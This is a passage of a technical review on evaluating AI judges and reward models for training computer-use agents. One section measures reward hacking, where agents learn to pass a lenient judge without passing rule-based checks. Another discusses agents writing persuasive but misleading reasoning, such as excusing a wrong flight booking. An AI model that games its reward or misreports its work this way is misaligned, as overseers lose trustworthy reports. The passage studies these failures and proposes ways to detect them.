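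The same rescaling can penalize an attempt that is as good as the others. If four successful attempts of equal quality score 0.94, 0.92, 0.92 and 0.90, the last one gets an advantage of −1.41, and training discourages it. A yes/no judge would give all four the same score, so the group would have no effect on training. RewardBench 2 tests for this fault with prompts that have several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on them if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, by more than the right answers differ from each other.

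A judge can also score well on a benchmark by recognising which tasks are easy. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of attempts on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, and a judge gives 0.9 to every attempt at an easy task and 0.2 to every attempt at a hard one. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right 80% of the time and has an area under the ROC curve of 0.80. In GRPO, it provides no training signal, because all attempts at a task get the same score.

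On benchmarks, SeekJudge scores an attempt using seven ratings, two of which describe whether the task is impossible and whether its wording is ambiguous. Wan and colleagues left these two out of the version used for training because ratings that depend only on the task can't distinguish between attempts at the same task.

### Good at selection, poor in training

Malik and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with their performance in both uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, and about 70% are previously unused requests from real people. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25% on these.

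In a test of selection, 113 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers written by a small chat model, Tulu 3 8B SFT. The questions came from seven test sets in areas such as maths, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.91, but it treats the reward models as independent, and many differ only in their training settings.

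Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak chat model because the stronger ones they tried answered so many questions correctly that the choice among 16 answers revealed little about the reward models. A developer with a strong policy may therefore find the benchmark less informative.

For the training test, they trained the same chat model separately with each of 17 reward models. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that, like GRPO, limits how far each update can change the policy. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine test sets. The table shows six of the runs. "Tulu" and "Skywork" are collections of human or model preferences between answers, and the PPO prompts came from Tulu.

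| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

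The reward model in the top row is the best of the 17 on the benchmark and at selection, but training with it raised the policy's average by only 0.4 points. Training with another reward model, which scored 49.8 on the benchmark, raised the average by 6.1 points.

Across all 17 runs, the correlation between benchmark score and training result is 0.72, calculated from the published figures. Without the three worst reward models, which Malik and colleagues made bad on purpose, it is −0.72. It turns negative because Malik and colleagues also deliberately included high-scoring models that didn't match the policy or the training prompts. The nine models that did match have benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.7, but their training results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark could therefore identify a terrible reward model but couldn't rank the reasonable ones. Malik and colleagues found the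 same pattern with three older benchmarks.

They conclude that the reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The match has to be surprisingly close, because even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT, which share a base model and differ only in later training, were too different. Relaxing the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point didn't close the gap. The experiments don't establish the cause, so it is hard to know when the rule applies. The results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they wouldn't show whether a policy improved and then collapsed.

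Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's recipe to train their own from their policy's base model, instead of using the published reward model directly. For agents, this could produce a judge that is too lenient toward the policy. In DRACO, the policy was much more lenient than GPT-5.4 when it judged its own attempts. That is an extreme case, since the judge and the policy were the same model, and a separately trained judge from the same base model might not have this problem.

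All this evidence concerns chat models and whole responses. Step-level judges score actions whose results come from an environment. Many of these judges are general models that write out a verdict, while most of the reward models here produce only a number. The warning about selection and training probably applies to agents too, but the lineage rule might not.

### Two judges with the same step F1

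SeekJudge-9B and CUAJudge, running on GPT-5-mini, have nearly the same F1 on CUAStepBench's error steps, at 38.0 and 37.9. But agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded on 29.8% of the test tasks, averaged over both policies, compared with 24.8% for those trained with CUAJudge. The comparison has several flaws, so it doesn't clearly show that the benchmark fails to predict training results.

CUAJudge's step labels, which came from SeekJudge's prompt, were not used in training. Wan and colleagues gave the agent only CUAJudge's yes/no verdict on each attempt, but they used SeekJudge's full reward, which includes step scores and is fitted to the untrained policies' attempts. They don't name the model that ran CUAJudge during training. If it was Qwen3-VL-8B, the relevant step F1 is 21.2.

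One pair of runs is closer to a fair comparison because both judges answer only yes or no. After training on Impress tasks, UI-TARS reached 33.5% with CUAJudge and 35.9% with SeekJudge's yes/no verdict, a difference well within the noise. It reached 38.8% with SeekJudge's full reward, so more than half of SeekJudge's lead in this setting disappears without the full reward.

F1 on whole attempts matches the training results better. On CUAStepBench, SeekJudge-9B ranks first, CUAJudge second with either model, and OS-Themis last with an F1 of 59.8. The agents trained with these judges ranked in the same order. But three judges would match that order by chance one time in six, and the agents trained with CUAJudge and OS-Themis scored less than a point apart.

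Shang and colleagues compare step labels more cleanly, because they added their own judge's step scores and SeekJudge's to training in the same way. When both judges run on Qwen3.6-27B, theirs has a step F1 of 39.9 on CUAStepBench and SeekJudge has 36.3. The agent trained with their judge also did better, scoring 34.5% against 31.4% for the one trained with SeekJudge. If the training run used SeekJudge-9B instead, SeekJudge's F1 would be about 38, which is still lower than their judge's.

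The two judges differ only slightly in F1 but behave very differently. Shang and colleagues' judge catches 57.2% of the wrong steps, while SeekJudge catches 30.8%. If the benchmark has 500 wrong steps, Shang and colleagues' judge also raises about 650 false alarms, compared with about 200 for SeekJudge. Catching more errors was perhaps worth the extra false alarms in training. But the judges also grade the remaining steps differently, which F1 doesn't measure, and comparing only two judges isn't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

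### Measuring reward hacking during training

To see whether agents were exploiting their judges, Wan and colleagues graded every training attempt by Qwen3-VL-8B twice, once with the judge whose scores the agent was learning from and once with OSWorld's rule-based check. Let $J$ be the share of attempts that pass the judge and $G$ the share that pass the rule-based check. If $J$ rises faster than $G$, the agent is learning to pass the judge in ways that don't pass the rule-based check. The table shows the changes in $J$ and $G$ over 75 updates, in percentage points, averaged over three sets of tasks.

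| Judge | Rise in J | Rise in G | Rise not confirmed by the rules | J − G at the start | J − G at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 12.4 |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | 25.0 | −7.4 | 17.7 |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.9 | −16.9 | −13.9 |

CUAJudge produced the largest improvement of the three when measured by its own verdicts, but the rules confirmed only about a sixth of it. At first CUAJudge passed fewer attempts than the rules did, but it ended up passing far more. A benchmark of the untrained agent's attempts would have shown the initial strictness but not the later leniency.

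The difference $J - G$ equals the share of attempts that only the judge passes minus the share that only the rules pass. So by the end, at least 17.7% of all attempts were ones that CUAJudge passed and the rules failed. That share is higher if the rules also passed some attempts that CUAJudge failed.

A judge that is hard to exploit doesn't necessarily improve an agent much in training. OS-Themis has the smallest unconfirmed rise, but mainly because its agent improved so little by either measure. The unconfirmed part is 37% of the rise in $J$ for OS-Themis and 31% for SeekJudge.

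The rules also make mistakes, so some of the unconfirmed successes may be real. This is unlikely to explain most of CUAJudge's result, since the rules would have had to wrongly fail many more attempts as training went on. The measurements also cover only one policy, and the pass rates are moving averages, which respond slowly to recent changes. SeekJudge's agent also learned from a graded score, which it could have inflated without turning more failures into passes.

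On the test tasks, averaged over both policies, agents trained with CUAJudge or OS-Themis did worse at the end of training than after the first 15 updates, while agents trained with the rules kept improving. Agents trained with SeekJudge were ahead at all five tests. The decline with CUAJudge and OS-Themis, the two weaker judges, looks like over-optimisation, although overfitting to a few dozen training tasks could also contribute.

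### Whether a judge should see the agent's reasoning

Most agents write out some reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before each action. If a judge gives higher scores when this reasoning is convincing, training rewards convincing reasoning. An agent that has booked the wrong flight might learn to write "the customer will surely prefer the later departure", since that raises its score without fixing the booking. The reasoning would then also become less useful to anyone who reads it to find out what the agent is doing.

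A developer can remove the direct incentive by hiding the chain of thought from the judge during training. The judge would still see the agent's actions, tool results and messages to the customer. The agent could still write a false final message, so the judge would have to check the claims in it.

An agent's written reasoning can help a judge understand a step. The record of a computer-use agent may show only that it clicked a point on the screen. If the agent also wrote that it was looking for the fare rules, the judge can assess whether the click served that purpose. Without that note, a sensible search that finds nothing may look like a mistake.

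Showing a judge the agent's reasoning seems to help only modestly on fixed attempts, since hiding only the thoughts lowered the judges' accuracy on OSReward by 1.8 points. Sun and colleagues recommend keeping the full text when labelling data to train a judge. But the agents in their benchmark could not adapt to the judges, so the test measures how much the reasoning improves a judge's accuracy, not the damage that showing it might do in training. A developer might reasonably show the reasoning to a judge that audits finished work and hide it from one that supplies rewards.

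Shang and colleagues' system uses the agent's written responses to divide an attempt into subgoals, but its judge then checks the screenshots to decide whether the actions worked. One of the system's prompts includes the warning that the agent's text "does not prove correctness or execution". Adding screenshots to the subgoal stage lowered accuracy on *CUARewardBench* from 81.3% to 80.4%, or about three of its 346 actions, so the text alone was enough for grouping the steps.

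An agent could still influence the result by describing a pointless detour as a subgoal, such as "verify the fare rules", and then carrying it out well. The subgoal's own score offers some protection, because a low one lowers the score of every action within it. It is unclear whether this would be enough against an agent that trained for longer. A direct test would be to train the same agent twice, with the judge reading its reasoning in only one of the runs, and compare how far $J$ diverges from $G$ in each.

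### What a more predictive benchmark would contain

The most important addition to a benchmark would be attempts by agents that trained on a judge's scores. A fixed collection would help, especially if it came from training with several different judges, but attempts that fool one judge may not fool another. A benchmark could therefore specify a short training run for each new judge, after which people label a sample of attempts from the beginning and end of the run.

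Detecting a rise in false acceptances from 10% to 20% would take about 200 failed attempts from each stage. OSReward needed 47 minutes per attempt, and at that rate the work would take over 300 hours for each judge. Where rule-based checks exist, people could label only the attempts on which the judge and the rules disagree. This would take much less time but would miss the attempts that both get wrong.

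The benchmark would also need several attempts at each task, preferably by the same policy. CUAStepBench has one attempt per task, so it can't test the comparison that GRPO makes. AgentProcessBench has five, but they come from five models of very different ability, and attempts by a single policy are probably harder to tell apart. If $S_g$ and $F_g$ are the successful and failed attempts at task $g$, and $R_i$ is the judge's score for attempt $i$, a suitable measure is

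$$\text{WithinAcc} = \frac{\sum_g\sum_{i\in S_g}\sum_{j\in F_g}\mathbf{1}[R_i > R_j]}{\sum_g |S_g|\,|F_g|},$$

with ties counting as half. The judge that only recognises easy tasks would get 50%, the same as guessing.

This measure uses only the order of the scores, so the benchmark should also publish the judge's scores from more than one run. Researchers could then compare the score gaps between good and bad attempts with the random variation in each score, and check whether equally good attempts get similar scores. For step scores, they could calculate the advantages a training formula would produce and compare them with the advantages from human labels.

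Finally, researchers need to train agents with many different judges and publish the results beside the benchmark scores. Each of Wan and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight A100 graphics processors. Testing 17 judges three times each, on one policy and one set of tasks, would take about 51 days on the same hardware. Even with 17 judges, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval from about 0.33 to 0.88. The runs would have to use the same formula to turn every judge's scores into rewards, since otherwise a difference like the one between SeekJudge and CUAJudge could come from the formula. They would also need policies from more than one model family, to test whether the lineage effect in chat models applies to agents.
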